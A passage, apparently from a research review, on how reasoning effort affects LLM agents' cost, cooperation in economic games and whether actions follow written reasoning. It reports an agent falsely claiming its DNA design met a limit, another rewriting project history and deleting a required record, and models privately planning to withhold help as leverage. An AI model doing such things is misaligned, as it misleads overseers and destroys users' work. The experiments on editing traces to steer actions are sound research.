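Turning reasoning off doesn't always save money either. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 5.4 calls at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning off, which cost 4.58 times as much. A little reasoning seems to have saved the agent many unnecessary steps. Comparisons that count only the tokens in the trace would therefore make direct mode look cheaper than it was.

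### When more thinking leads to worse choices

"Overthinking" can mean that extra reasoning wastes tokens or that it leads to a worse action. The results on token use are good evidence of waste, but the evidence for worse actions is much weaker.

Anthropic warns that max effort on Claude Opus 4.7 can lead to overthinking on some tasks, such as those that require structured output. Its migration guide has a similar warning about simpler tasks on Opus 5. Neither warning includes figures.

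Sun and colleagues describe two cases in which a model did worse at a higher effort setting. In one, GPT-5.6-sol had to design a DNA sequence that met a numerical limit. At its highest setting, it reported that its sequence met the limit, but the sequence failed the benchmark's check. At low effort, it passed. In the other, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a software project's files. At maximum effort, it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record that the task required it to keep. It passed at a lower setting.

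The first case may be an unlucky run. The second is more suggestive, because an agent that does more work has more chances to break something. But the harm there came from an unnecessary action, and the agent might have thought just as long without taking it.

More checking didn't reliably prevent such mistakes. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the behaviour in a sample of runs. On Terminal-Bench tasks that the tested Sonnet 5 agent passed at both its lowest and highest settings, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. The agent therefore often did extra checking without changing the result. These comparisons exclude tasks whose result changed, so they can't show how often checking turned a failure into a pass.

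To show that longer reasoning harms a particular decision, a researcher would have to repeat the same task many times at each effort setting. Detecting a drop in success from 80% to 60% on one task takes about 80 runs per setting. She would also have to separate the effect of longer reasoning from the other effects of the effort setting. For example, she could stop the agent at the same point in the same history, vary only the effort for the next action, and compare how often it chose well.

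### Choosing effort for each task or step

If low effort is enough for many tasks, an agent could start at the lowest setting and move up only when a correctness check fails. Sun and colleagues tested this method, which they call naïve laddering. It matched or beat the success rate of a fixed top setting for every model and benchmark, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. Asking a model to choose its own effort from the task description was unreliable.

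The comparison gives laddering an advantage because it allows another attempt after each failure, while a fixed setting gets only one attempt. In the earlier example, trying GPT-5.6-sol at high effort and then at xhigh would solve 81 of the 89 tasks, more than either setting alone, but two attempts at the same setting might do as well.

The savings are easier to explain. With only two settings, let p be the success rate at low effort, and c_low and c_high the costs of one attempt. Laddering is cheaper than always using high effort if

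c_low + (1 − p) · c_high < c_high

which simplifies to p > c_low / c_high. If the high setting costs 2.51 times as much, low effort has to succeed at least 40% of the time. If it costs 4.54 times as much, 22% is enough. The calculation assumes that an attempt costs the same whether or not the task is hard, which probably makes laddering look a little too good.

Laddering also needs a reliable check and a task that the agent can restart. A programming agent can often run tests and restore the original files, but an agent that has cancelled the wrong booking can't rely on a second attempt.

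*ARES* avoids this by using a router, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to choose the effort before each step. To train the router, the researchers collect successful runs at high effort and keep the shortest one for each task. At every step of that run, they have the agent choose an action three times at each effort level. The router learns to predict, from the history so far, the lowest level that reproduces the original action in most of the attempts.

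The largest reduction in reasoning tokens, the 52.7% mentioned earlier, was on TAU-Bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents. Performance there also improved slightly. Unlike a model given only the task description, the router can respond to what happens during the task, such as a search that returns nothing useful.

The training labels have some weaknesses. If several actions would work equally well, the agent may keep choosing different ones, and the step will seem to need more effort than it does. The researchers also discard a step if no level reproduces the action reliably, which may remove some of the hardest decisions. The router learns to write a short rationale before choosing a level, but its training examples were written by a stronger model that had already been told the correct level. These rationales are therefore rationalisations, like CogRouter's training traces.

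Further reinforcement learning can teach the router how its choices affect later steps. Completing a task earns a reward of 5, and the penalty for the chosen effort applies only if the agent succeeds, so the router gains nothing by choosing low effort and failing. The AdaptThink reward, as Yang and colleagues printed it, carried that risk.

Cost falls by a smaller percentage than reasoning tokens do, because input is also billed. For GPT-5.6-sol at xhigh on SWE-Bench Pro, input accounted for $0.60 of the $1.24 average cost. Even if all the output were reasoning, cutting it by 52.7% would reduce the total cost by only about 27%.

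Changing effort between steps can also make the input more expensive. Developers usually pay less for text that the provider has cached from an earlier request, but Anthropic warns that changing the overall effort setting can invalidate some or all of that cache. Several of its recent models avoid this by accepting a new effort level mid-conversation. LangChain's *reasoning effort*, a documentation page for the agent-building library, describes a similar feature for GPT-6, where the new level applies from a chosen message onward. With these models, a harness could set high effort when the agent finds the workshop door locked and return to low effort once it has a new plan, without the developer paying full price to process the whole history again.

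## How deliberation affects cooperation and competition

Researchers use economic games to study choices in which what benefits the agent leaves someone else worse off. In most of the 2025 experiments, models gave less to others when they reasoned more, but results from 2026 are more mixed. These choices are harder to score than a task such as finding a thermometer, because whether giving less is a worse decision depends on the agent's goal, which the prompts usually didn't state.

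### Why keeping the money pays

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a public goods game played in groups of four. Each player starts with 100 points and either contributes them all to a shared pot or keeps them. The game doubles the contributions and splits the total equally among all four players, so a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back from that contribution.

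| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

A player always ends up with 50 more points by keeping their points than by contributing them. But if all four players keep their points, each ends up with 100, whereas each would have 200 if all four contributed.

Li and Shirado also used a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to give up 100 points so that the other receives 200. In a third game, the dictator game, a player decides how much of 100 points to give to a partner who has none.

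The prompts include the rules but don't give the model a goal. They also describe the preferable strategies, the level of trust and future interaction as uncertain.

### More reasoning in the same model

The cleanest comparisons vary only how much a single model reasons. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 public goods games when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado required it to write out reasoning steps first, its contribution rate fell by about 60% with five or six steps and was 33% with 15. In a separate test, they showed GPT-4o its first answer and asked it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again, which reduced cooperation by 57.7%.

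Both prompts may have affected the answers in ways other than adding reasoning. A request to respond again can suggest that the first answer was wrong, and "consider the outcomes" directs attention to the payoffs. A control that asked for a second answer without any reflection would help isolate the effect of asking again. In the prompts Li and Shirado print, the cooperative choice was always Option A, and they acknowledge that they didn't randomise the order. If GPT-4o tends to pick the first option when it answers immediately, part of the drop in cooperation could come from a weakening of that tendency.

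They also switched native reasoning on and off in two models and compared three pairs of separate models. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials and the average percentage it gave away in the dictator game.

| Comparison | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same model, reasoning off → on** | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 41 → 32 |
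| Qwen3-30B | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 | 50 → 10 |
| **Different models** | | | |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 50 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 47 → 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 49 → 28 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in both models where it could be turned on. Qwen stopped cooperating altogether in two games, while Claude still cooperated more than 90% of the time. So reasoning doesn't lead every model to choose selfishly, even when the payoffs favour it.

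The differences between GPT-4o and o1 are large, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning. Li and Shirado assume that models from the same family share much of their training data and design. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compares the two generations over 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and cautions that they also differ in scale, training data, training on human feedback and safety tuning. Any of these could change how generous a model is.

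Reasoning models also tended to punish less, though this pattern was less consistent. In one game, the model sees a player take points from somebody else and can spend points to penalise the taker. GPT-4o did so 98% of the time, and the reasoning model o1 did so 59% of the time. But DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3, as did Claude with thinking on compared with thinking off.

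### Repeated play

To test whether selfish choices pay off later, Li and Shirado had groups of four agents play ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating at a very high rate, while all-o1 groups stayed at around 20%. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%. GPT-4o contributed less over time and o1 a little more.

In the mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds, by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. But groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. Li and Shirado report average earnings of 3,932 points for the all-GPT-4o groups and 740 for the all-o1 groups. These figures fit a group's combined gain over what its members would have if they all kept their money, which can't exceed 4,000 points. They can't be individual players' total payoffs, because a player who always kept the money would have at least 1,000 points after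 ten rounds. If they are group gains, the GPT-4o groups got 98% of the maximum and the o1 groups 19%.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a longer game with seven agents and 15 rounds. Each agent had 20 tokens per round to contribute or keep, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6. Agents also chose each round whether to join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. A member could spend one token to give another member one token or to take three away from them. The prompts again gave no goal.

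| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 48.07 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 39.83 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 43.49 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 43.71 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 36.95 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. Over time, contributions from o1-mini collapsed towards zero, while o3-mini at low and medium effort contributed a nearly fixed amount. Both kinds of model had to justify each decision in words, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of writing reasons.

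In the comparison within one model, by contrast, o3-mini contributed more at each higher effort setting. The high setting had only one run, so its contribution figure is weak evidence. In that run, agents contributed an average of 12.57 tokens but earned 36.95 per round, less than the 40 they would each have earned with no contributions or punishments. Without punishments, that level of contribution should have earned them about 47.5. Rewards cancel out across the group and each punishment token destroys four tokens in total, so the gap implies that each agent spent about 2.6 tokens per round on punishing others.

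GPT-4o-mini, a traditional model, contributed more than GPT-4o but earned less than the reasoning model o1-preview. This is an exception to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' conclusion that traditional models consistently earned more than reasoning models.

### Newer models and attempts to raise cooperation

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers a wider set of games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. It compares standard and thinking versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek. Thinking made little difference to Gemini's cooperation. The two DeepSeek models differed most, but R1, the thinking version, cooperated more than V3, the reverse of what Li and Shirado found. The DeepSeek result is a fairly serious problem for any general claim that reasoning makes models selfish.

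Models that answer without reasoning don't reliably cooperate. In the tests without reasoning in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, however much history it saw. But in another dilemma, Llama 4 Scout's cooperation rate was 0.7% with a history length of two, 99.3% with three and 0% with five. If an experiment tested Scout at only one history length, the measured effect of reasoning could depend heavily on which length it used.

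Some changes to the prompt can make models more cooperative. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce cooperation. But when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a narrative, the behaviour of Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini stayed largely the same.

A reasoning agent could have a good argument for responding to such a signal. Let q be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoffs are:

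give: 200q

keep: 100q + 300(1 − q) = 300 − 200q

Giving is better if q is above 3/4. This comparison treats the agent's own choice as evidence about the other player's, which some decision theorists reject because one choice doesn't cause the other. An agent that accepts the argument might cooperate more after thinking, if it believes the other player is similar enough to it.

Another option is to prescribe what the agent thinks about. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* describes Social Chain-of-Thought, which has the model predict the other player's move before choosing its own. This should help when two players need to choose the same option. It's less likely to help in a public goods game, because keeping the money earns the agent more whatever it expects the others to do.

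### Whether keeping the money is a mistake

To earn as much as possible in a single round with strangers, an agent should keep its points. GPT-4o's immediate choice to contribute is then a mistake, which reasoning corrects. To maximise the group's total, the agent should contribute, since each contribution raises that total by 100 points.

Li and Shirado did not specify whose payoff the model should maximise, so it had to choose a goal itself. In the five-step trace they describe, GPT-4o's last step was to account for uncertainty and maximise self-interest. The earlier steps compare the consequences of each choice, but such comparisons cannot determine whose payoff should count.

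Self-interest doesn't settle the matter either if the game may continue. Suppose the other three players contribute until somebody stops, and then never contribute again. Let δ be the chance of another round after each one. Always contributing is worth 200/(1 − δ). Keeping the points from now on is worth 250 in this round and 100 in each later one, or 250 + 100δ/(1 − δ). Contributing is at least as good if

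δ ≥ 1/3

So even a selfish agent should contribute if it expects the others to behave this way and thinks another round is reasonably likely. The prompt did not specify how the others would behave or how likely another round was, so keeping the points was defensible but not the only correct choice.

The case is clearer when agents lose nothing by helping. In the environment used in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), an agent gains nothing by withholding help, and unconditional cooperation is better than any trading strategy. o3 and GPT-5-mini still started to describe the task in terms of trade, though nothing in the environment called for it. Some models' private thoughts included explicit plans to withhold help or use it as leverage, which is a worse decision by the task's own standard. GPT-4.1-mini rarely wrote about withholding anything but still did poorly, because it wasn't competent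 enough at the task.

More cooperation isn't always better for people outside the game, as Li and Shirado also point out. Two sellers who agree to keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense.

A more informative experiment would tell the same model to maximise its own points, tell it to maximise the group's points, or give it no goal, and run each version with reasoning on and off. If reasoning lowered cooperation only when the prompt gave no goal, it would be changing which goal the model adopts. If it also lowered cooperation when the model was told to maximise the group's points, it would be making the model worse at the task.

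### AMPO and four modes for conversation

In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents to choose among four thinking modes in conversations where each agent has a goal. The agent writes a token for the mode and then fills in that mode's fields. Nine months later, CogRouter applied a similar idea to household and science tasks.

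| Mode | What the model writes before its reply |
|---|---|
| 1. Intuitive Response | Nothing |
| 2. Intentional Analysis | The other person's intent, its own speaking style, a draft reply |
| 3. Strategic Adaptation | The same, plus the history, its goal, an assessment and a strategy |
| 4. Prospective Deduction | The same, but with several strategies, a simulation of each and a combined result |

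After fine-tuning on examples of all four modes, the agent learns through Adaptive Mode Policy Optimization (AMPO), which adds together two scores. One compares each reply's reward with the group's average, as GRPO does. The other compares each mode's average reward with the average across modes, but if all the replies earn the same reward, it favours modes with shorter replies. The reward depends on a language model's judgement of how far the reply advances the agent's goal, and it is lower if the reply is too long.

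Wang and colleagues tested the agents on SOTOPIA, a set of role-played conversations in which each character has a private goal. GPT-4o rated how well the agent achieved its goal from 0 to 10 and scored six other measures, including the relationship between the characters. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B talking to itself on the 70 hardest tasks. "Overall" is the average of all seven measures.

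| Training | Goal | Overall | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 only | 7.08 | 3.40 | 101 |
| Mode 2 only | 7.28 | 2.80 | 572 |
| Mode 3 only | 7.43 | 3.12 | 736 |
| Mode 4 only | 7.62 | 3.31 | 972 |
| GRPO, no modes | 7.32 | 3.16 | 866 |
| GRPO, four modes | 7.44 | 3.41 | 905 |
| AMPO, four modes | 7.85 | 3.54 | 647 |

Deeper modes helped agents achieve their own goals, but the agent that wrote no reasoning had the best overall score of the four single-mode agents. On the full set of tasks, it nearly tied with the Mode 4 agent. More deliberation therefore improved the measure that training rewarded without improving the conversation as a whole. AMPO did better on both measures.

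GRPO drifted towards using Mode 4 at every turn, much as it drifted to Level 4 in CogRouter. The AMPO agent used Mode 4 on 53% of the first four turns and Mode 1 on half of turns 14 to 20. AMPO used 29% fewer tokens than GRPO with the same modes, but the penalty on long replies saved more tokens. Without that penalty, AMPO's average rose from 647 to 1,617 tokens.

Untrained reasoning models did poorly in these conversations. On the hardest tasks, o1 scored 5.69 for achieving its goal when talking to itself, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o. It scored 6.65 when talking to GPT-4o, so much of its low score seems to have come from being paired with itself.

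The trained agents also did better in negotiations they hadn't practised. In a buying and selling negotiation with GPT-4o, Qwen's average profit rose from 11.90 before training to 17.94 after AMPO. The two parties' combined profit rose from 13.87 to 23.96, so GPT-4o gained as well. An agent trained to pursue its own goal can therefore leave its partner better off. GRPO produced nearly the same combined profit (23.67), so choosing a mode probably wasn't the main reason for the increase.

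### More structure and human-like play

An agent can be too clever for researchers who want it to play like a person, for instance to simulate a market. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) tested 25 agent configurations on a guessing game and collected more than 2,000 samples of reasoning. Two players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the one closer to two-thirds of their average wins. With two players the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best choice. Only 23% of the human players chose it.

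Of the 25 configurations, 24 used Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and one was a mathematical model of learning from economics. The simpler agents picked a number in one step, while the others first predicted the other player's guess in a separate call. Each agent had either no profile, a short role or a full biography. Half of them also had to answer three questions: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person should do.

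Trencsenyi and colleagues measured how many levels of "they think that I think" reasoning each guess implied. A guess of 33 corresponds to one level, because it is the best reply to players whose guesses average 50, and a guess of 22 corresponds to two. The most elaborate Haiku agent came within 0.02 levels of the human average. The most elaborate Sonnet agent was off by 2.11 levels, while the plainest was off by 1.16. Across all the agents, the total amount of structure did not correlate significantly with human-likeness.

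Even the Haiku result depends on the measure. When Trencsenyi and colleagues compared the full distribution of guesses instead of the average, the closest match was a Haiku agent that predicted its opponent but had no profile and no questions to answer.

The structure also changed how often Sonnet chose 0, the best choice. Without a profile, the one-step agent chose 0 in 2 of 100 games. Adding the three questions raised this to 52, far more often than people choose it. When the agent also had to predict its opponent's guess first, the number fell to 8. The prediction may have led it away from 0, since an agent that has just predicted a guess of 33 can answer 22 without working out that 0 beats any higher number.

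## Whether the action follows the written reasoning

Adding three questions to Sonnet's prompt made it pick the best number far more often, but the new prompt might have changed its choice regardless of what it wrote in answer. Testing this possibility requires editing the written reasoning.

When researchers do this with text-based agents, the action usually follows the trace, even when the trace is wrong for the situation. Driving systems that write out reasons before they steer respond much less to the trace.

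### Moving files while the locks change

The most detailed experiments are in *Computation, Not Memory*, which Mouseli and Moayedi released in October 2026. Their agent manages three log files and a file called report.txt. Its task is to move every unlocked log file into an archive folder, never touch a locked file, and leave report.txt locked at the end. It has eight turns and issues one command per turn.

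The agent sees every file's lock state at the start. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on one file. An announcement names the file but doesn't give the lock's new state. The agent can use a turn to check a lock, or it can work out the state from the history by counting the toggles since the last known state. The state differs from the last known one only if that count is odd.

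In an episode that Mouseli and Moayedi present, alpha.log starts unlocked and the other three files start locked. The last two columns show the files' actual lock states after each turn, which the agent doesn't see.

| Turn | Command | Reply | beta.log | gamma.log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to the logs folder | Done | locked | locked |
| 2 | List the files | beta.log, gamma.log; job toggled gamma.log | locked | unlocked |
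| 3 | Check gamma.log | Unlocked | locked | unlocked |
| 4 | Move gamma.log | Done; job toggled beta.log | unlocked | unlocked |
| 5 | Check beta.log | Unlocked | unlocked | unlocked |
| 6 | Move beta.log | Done; job toggled beta.log | locked | unlocked |
| 7 | Check beta.log | Locked | locked | unlocked |
| 8 | Finish | | locked | unlocked |

The agent succeeded. The list at turn 2 doesn't include alpha.log, so the file must already have been in the archive. But this agent wrote no reasoning, and it used three of its eight turns to check locks it could have worked out without checking.

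Suppose the agent had left beta.log alone until turn 7. That file started locked, and the job had toggled its lock twice, so it was locked again. An agent that counted only one of the two announcements would try to move it. The command would fail, but the attempt would still break the rule. Mouseli and Moayedi report the share of such violations among all attempts to move or delete a file still in the logs folder.

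### Writing a trace now and keeping old ones

Writing a trace might help an agent choose its next action, and keeping the trace in the prompt might let the agent refer back to it later. To separate these effects, Mouseli and Moayedi switched native reasoning on and off in two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and varied what stayed in the prompt from earlier turns. The models often wrote a short note outside the thinking block, just before a command, so these notes could be kept without the longer reasoning. Earlier commands and observations always stayed in the prompt, so every agent had the information it needed.

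The table shows the violation rate in percent. Each figure comes from 300 or 500 episodes.

| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mode | 22.8 | 15.2 | 28.5 |
| Reasoning, earlier text removed | 1.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Reasoning, earlier notes kept | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Reasoning, earlier notes and reasoning kept | 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

For Qwen3-8B, writing a trace at each turn lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points even though the harness deleted every trace before the next turn. Keeping all the earlier text lowered it by another 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The pattern for Qwen3.5-9B is similar but less certain.

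The reasoning agents didn't avoid violations by doing less. Qwen3-8B archived an average of 1.43 files per episode with reasoning and 0.82 without, and it completed the whole task in about 75% of episodes instead of 44%. It checked locks about twice as often in direct mode as with reasoning.

Better tracking of the locks explains only part of this improvement. In direct mode, Qwen3-8B broke the rule 112 times on log files. In 106 of those cases, the agent tried to move a file whose last stated value was "locked", although nothing had changed since. Writing a trace seems to have helped it apply the rule as well as keep track of the locks.

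Keeping earlier text helped agents that weren't reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions for each model and had the model choose the next command directly. When they kept all the earlier text instead of only the commands, violations fell from 21 to 5 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 5 for Qwen3.5-9B. Keeping only the short notes with the commands worked almost as well. Some of the improvement was caution, as Qwen3.5-9B also made fewer safe moves of log files: 24 with all the earlier text, compared with 67 when it reasoned without any earlier text.

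In episodes with sixteen turns and seven toggles, keeping the full reasoning also lowered the violation rate by 2.8 points, even for an agent that reasoned at every turn. Keeping only the notes made no difference. Agents in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld have 30 to 100 steps, so dropping old traces, as Yang and colleagues' printed template implies their harness does, might hurt them more than the eight-turn results suggest.

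Dropping old traces can also stop an agent from reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi ran Qwen3-8B with a plain-text prompt and a short worked example, which is closer to a prescribed format than a native thinking block is. When the history showed only commands, the model imitated that pattern and wrote fewer than 20 characters of reasoning on 87% of turns. Its violation rate was 17.7%, compared with 7.6% when its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. The old traces seem to have served partly as examples of how to reply. An agent trained on a format, as CogRouter's is, may be less prone to this than one that is only given instructions.

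### How notes go out of date

A note is correct only until the next relevant event. If an agent writes that beta.log is unlocked and the job then toggles the lock, the note becomes wrong but remains in the prompt.

For each model, Mouseli and Moayedi found 75 points where the agent's last note correctly recorded a log file as unlocked. They continued each history twice, once with no new event and once with an announcement that the job had toggled that file's lock. Moving the file was safe in the first version but broke the rule in the second. The table shows how many times out of 75 the agent moved the file in each version.

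| Agent | Qwen3-8B, no toggle | Qwen3-8B, after toggle | Qwen3.5-9B, no toggle | Qwen3.5-9B, after toggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mode, no notes | 10 | 10 | 32 | 20 |
| Direct mode, notes kept | 36 | 31 | 33 | 17 |
| Reasoning, notes kept | 52 | 21 | 40 | 1 |

In direct mode, the announcement barely changed Qwen3-8B's behavior. Its notes made it more likely to move the file when that was safe, and almost as likely to when it was no longer safe. With reasoning, it moved the file more often than before in the safe version and less often in the unsafe one.

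Qwen3-8B still made 21 unsafe moves after reasoning. In all 21 cases, the job had already toggled the same file earlier in the episode, as in the beta.log example. Eleven of the traces describe the file as toggled "again" but still end with the conclusion that it is unlocked. When the researchers labelled each announcement with the command it followed, without changing the reasoning format, unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13 in a fresh run. The labels didn't help in direct mode. So at least some of the mistakes came from confusing two similar events while reasoning.

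### Filler, borrowed traces and a correct table

A trace might help only because of the extra computation, which Verma and colleagues' placebo examples couldn't rule out.

Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions per model and replaced only the agent's own trace, which came between the history and the next command. The replacement was a row of dots with as many tokens as the original trace, a trace the model had written in a different episode, or an accurate table of every file's lock and location. The results table shows violations out of all attempts to move or delete a file.

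| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Trace from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Correct table | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own trace | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The dots didn't lower the violation rate, so extra tokens alone don't explain the benefit of reasoning here. These models presumably weren't trained to use dots, and a model that was might do better. The borrowed traces are a better control in that respect, since they are fluent and concern the same task. They didn't lower the violation rate either, and Qwen3-8B did much worse with them.

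Even when the correct table gave the agent every fact it needed right before the command, the agent still often tried to move files that the table listed as locked. With this table, Qwen3-8B also issued more move commands (148 instead of 79) and fewer checks (18 instead of 155), so its total number of violations rose even though its violation rate fell.

This is relevant to the Current state field in CogRouter's format, because an agent that fills in the field accurately may still need to write down what the state implies for its next action. The format requires this in the Reasoning field at Levels 2 to 4. But the table in this experiment came after an empty thinking block, an odd position, and an agent that writes its own summary of the state might use that summary better.

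The models' answers to direct questions didn't predict their actions well either. Mouseli and Moayedi asked each model whether a file was currently locked and measured how well its answers separated locked files from unlocked ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 when the last stated value was still current. It scored 0.28 when the job had since toggled the lock an odd number of times, which means it tended to give the outdated value. With its own reasoning trace, the second score rose to 0.77. Yet most of its violations on log files in direct mode involved locks that hadn't changed, where its answers were nearly perfect.

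They also copied the model's internal activations from a history in which a file was locked into the same history with the file unlocked. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, copying the activations for the later part of the history reproduced up to 57% of the difference in how likely the model was to move the file, but at most 19% of the difference in its answer about the lock. The model's answer and its action therefore drew on different parts of the prompt, so an operator who asks an agent what it knows may learn little about what it will do.

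### Swapping the traces

A trace from another episode is wrong in many ways at once, so Mouseli and Moayedi ran a more precise test using the trace swap described earlier, in which the two histories differ only in whether one log file started locked or unlocked.

In the main set, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs when given the trace for the unlocked version, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104. With their own traces, neither model moved the locked file.

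The swapped traces had almost their full effect, although it appeared in only 43 of 114 pairs. The same traces led Qwen3-8B to move the file in only 45 pairs when the file really was unlocked, because it often chose to do something else first. With the trace held constant, changing the history changed whether the agent moved the file in at most two pairs.

Next, they changed only the explicit statements about the lock, for example from "locked" to "unlocked", and left the rest of the model's own trace as it was. This changed whether the agent moved the file in just one pair. One edited trace from Qwen3.5-9B lists alpha.log as unlocked but ends with a plan not to touch it, and the agent leaves the file alone. The action seems to follow the plan at the end of the trace, even when an earlier statement contradicts it. The model wrote the plan before the edit, though, so the original lock statement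 may still have influenced the plan.

The last version of the test adds a toggle, so the file's current lock setting is the opposite of its starting one. The table shows how many times each model moved the file.

| Trace | Qwen3-8B, now locked | Qwen3-8B, now unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, now locked | Qwen3.5-9B, now unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
| Own | 4 | 37 | 7 | 12 |
| From the other version | 39 | 4 | 12 | 7 |

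There were 122 pairs for Qwen3-8B and 303 for Qwen3.5-9B. Without a reasoning trace, both models tended to act on the outdated value. With a trace, Qwen3-8B followed whichever one it had.

Swapping traces had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, probably because the traces it wrote after a toggle rarely led to a move. Traces for the unlocked version led to 12 moves in either history, and traces for the locked version led to 7 in either history. The model therefore probably still followed its traces, and its problem was in writing them.

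These experiments are strong evidence that the action depended on the trace in this task, but the task is small and both models come from one developer. The swaps are also artificial, since an agent's thinking block would not normally contain reasoning from another history. They show how the action would change if the trace were different, but not how often an agent's own traces are wrong in ordinary use. The result with the model's own trace is less artificial and also suggests that the action depended on the trace.

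All the agents wrote native reasoning instead of using thinking levels. In the tests with dots and tables, the median length was 1,717 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 162 for Qwen3.5-9B. A CogRouter trace at Levels 2 to 4 is usually shorter. Its last field already names the action, so swapping the whole trace would almost certainly change what the agent does. A more informative test would swap only the earlier fields and let the agent write the last one.

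### Other text-based agents

Cutting the reasoning trace off early is one way to check whether an agent is just copying its last line. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent sees a text map of a small maze and has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal by moving left, right, up or down.

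In one experiment, the model received the map from one decision and the start of the trace from another, in which the agent had gone a different way, and had to choose immediately. It gave the action that belonged to the borrowed trace an average probability of about 60% to 67%, and the one that belonged to the map 13% to 17%. This held whether the model received the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the borrowed trace. A trace is unlikely to have reached its conclusion after 10% of its length, so the model must also have relied on text before the conclusion, perhaps the description of where the agent was.

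Okcu and colleagues also tracked how the agent's preferred action changed as it wrote. On average, the agent switched six times, and it typically reached its final preference about halfway through the trace.

Editing the written reasoning could change even a settled preference. The researchers added one sentence asserting that the agent's second choice was correct. The agent switched every time when it had given the action it would otherwise have taken a probability below 70%, and still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 95% or above. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed the preferred action 9.6% of the time.

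In both this experiment and the file swaps, the model had to act straight after the edited text. An agent that could keep reasoning might notice that something was wrong, so these numbers may overstate how easily a bad sentence would mislead an agent in normal operation.

The closest test to CogRouter's setting uses ALFWorld. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) gave a model 400 choices between two actions and inserted a plausible but incorrect rationale for the worse one. The original model followed the rationale in 81.75% of cases and picked the better action in 2.25%. After being trained to evaluate actions, it followed the rationale in 28.25% of cases and picked the better action in 50.75%.

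The trained model depended less on the inserted text, which made it better at the task, though it still followed a wrong rationale more than a quarter of the time. Strong dependence on a trace is therefore not always desirable. It lets a person correct an agent by editing its reasoning, as Yao and colleagues did in 2022, but one bad sentence can also lead the agent to a bad action.

### Robots

Some robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. A few of these models write a reasoning trace before each short series of movements.

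Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested a model called DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tabletop tasks. They changed the names of objects in the instruction, in the reasoning trace, or in both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". Each condition had 600 attempts, and an attempt counted as a success only if the model completed the original task.

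| Instruction | Trace | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
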